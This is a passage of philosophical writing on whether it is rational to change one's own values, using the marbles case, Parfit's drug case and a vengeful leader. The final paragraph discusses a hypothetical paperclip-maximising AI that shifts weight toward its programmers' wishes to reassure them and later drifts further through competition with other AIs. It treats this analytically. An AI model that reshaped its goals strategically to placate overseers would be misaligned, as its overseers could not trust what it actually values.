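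In a harder version of the marbles case, the owner will hand over five marbles only to someone who comes to *hate* marbles. The person who agrees will end up with five marbles and wish he had none. Macintosh still thinks it can be rational to agree, because someone choosing now can only choose by what he wants now. If that person later finds that changing his values again would serve his new preferences, he should change them then.

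Parfit used a different case to argue that it can be rational to become disposed to act irrationally. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens a safe. The man takes a drug that makes him thoroughly irrational for a while, so that threats no longer affect him. Taking the drug is rational, but what he does under its influence is not.

The vengeful leader isn't confused in this way. He chooses effective means to an end he really has, so a follower of Hume has to say that launching the missiles is rational. Someone who thinks reasons come from what is worth achieving can disagree, because killing a million people for revenge is not worth doing, however useful it was to become someone who would do it. They could still approve of Dana's reciprocating, since returning cooperation is fair. Whether it is rational to act on new values therefore depends partly on whether a terminal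 value can be irrational.

Someone who accepts the rule still has to be careful about applying it repeatedly. Miller and colleagues describe an AI that at first wants only paperclips. To reassure its programmers, it starts giving equal weight to what they want. Later it gives a third of the weight to the flourishing of humanity, and after long competition with other AIs it gives paperclips only a small percentage. The AI judges each change by the values it has at the time, so its original values might have approved the first change but rejected the last. Under the rule, then, when the AI decided on the first change, it should have taken into account the later ones it could foresee.
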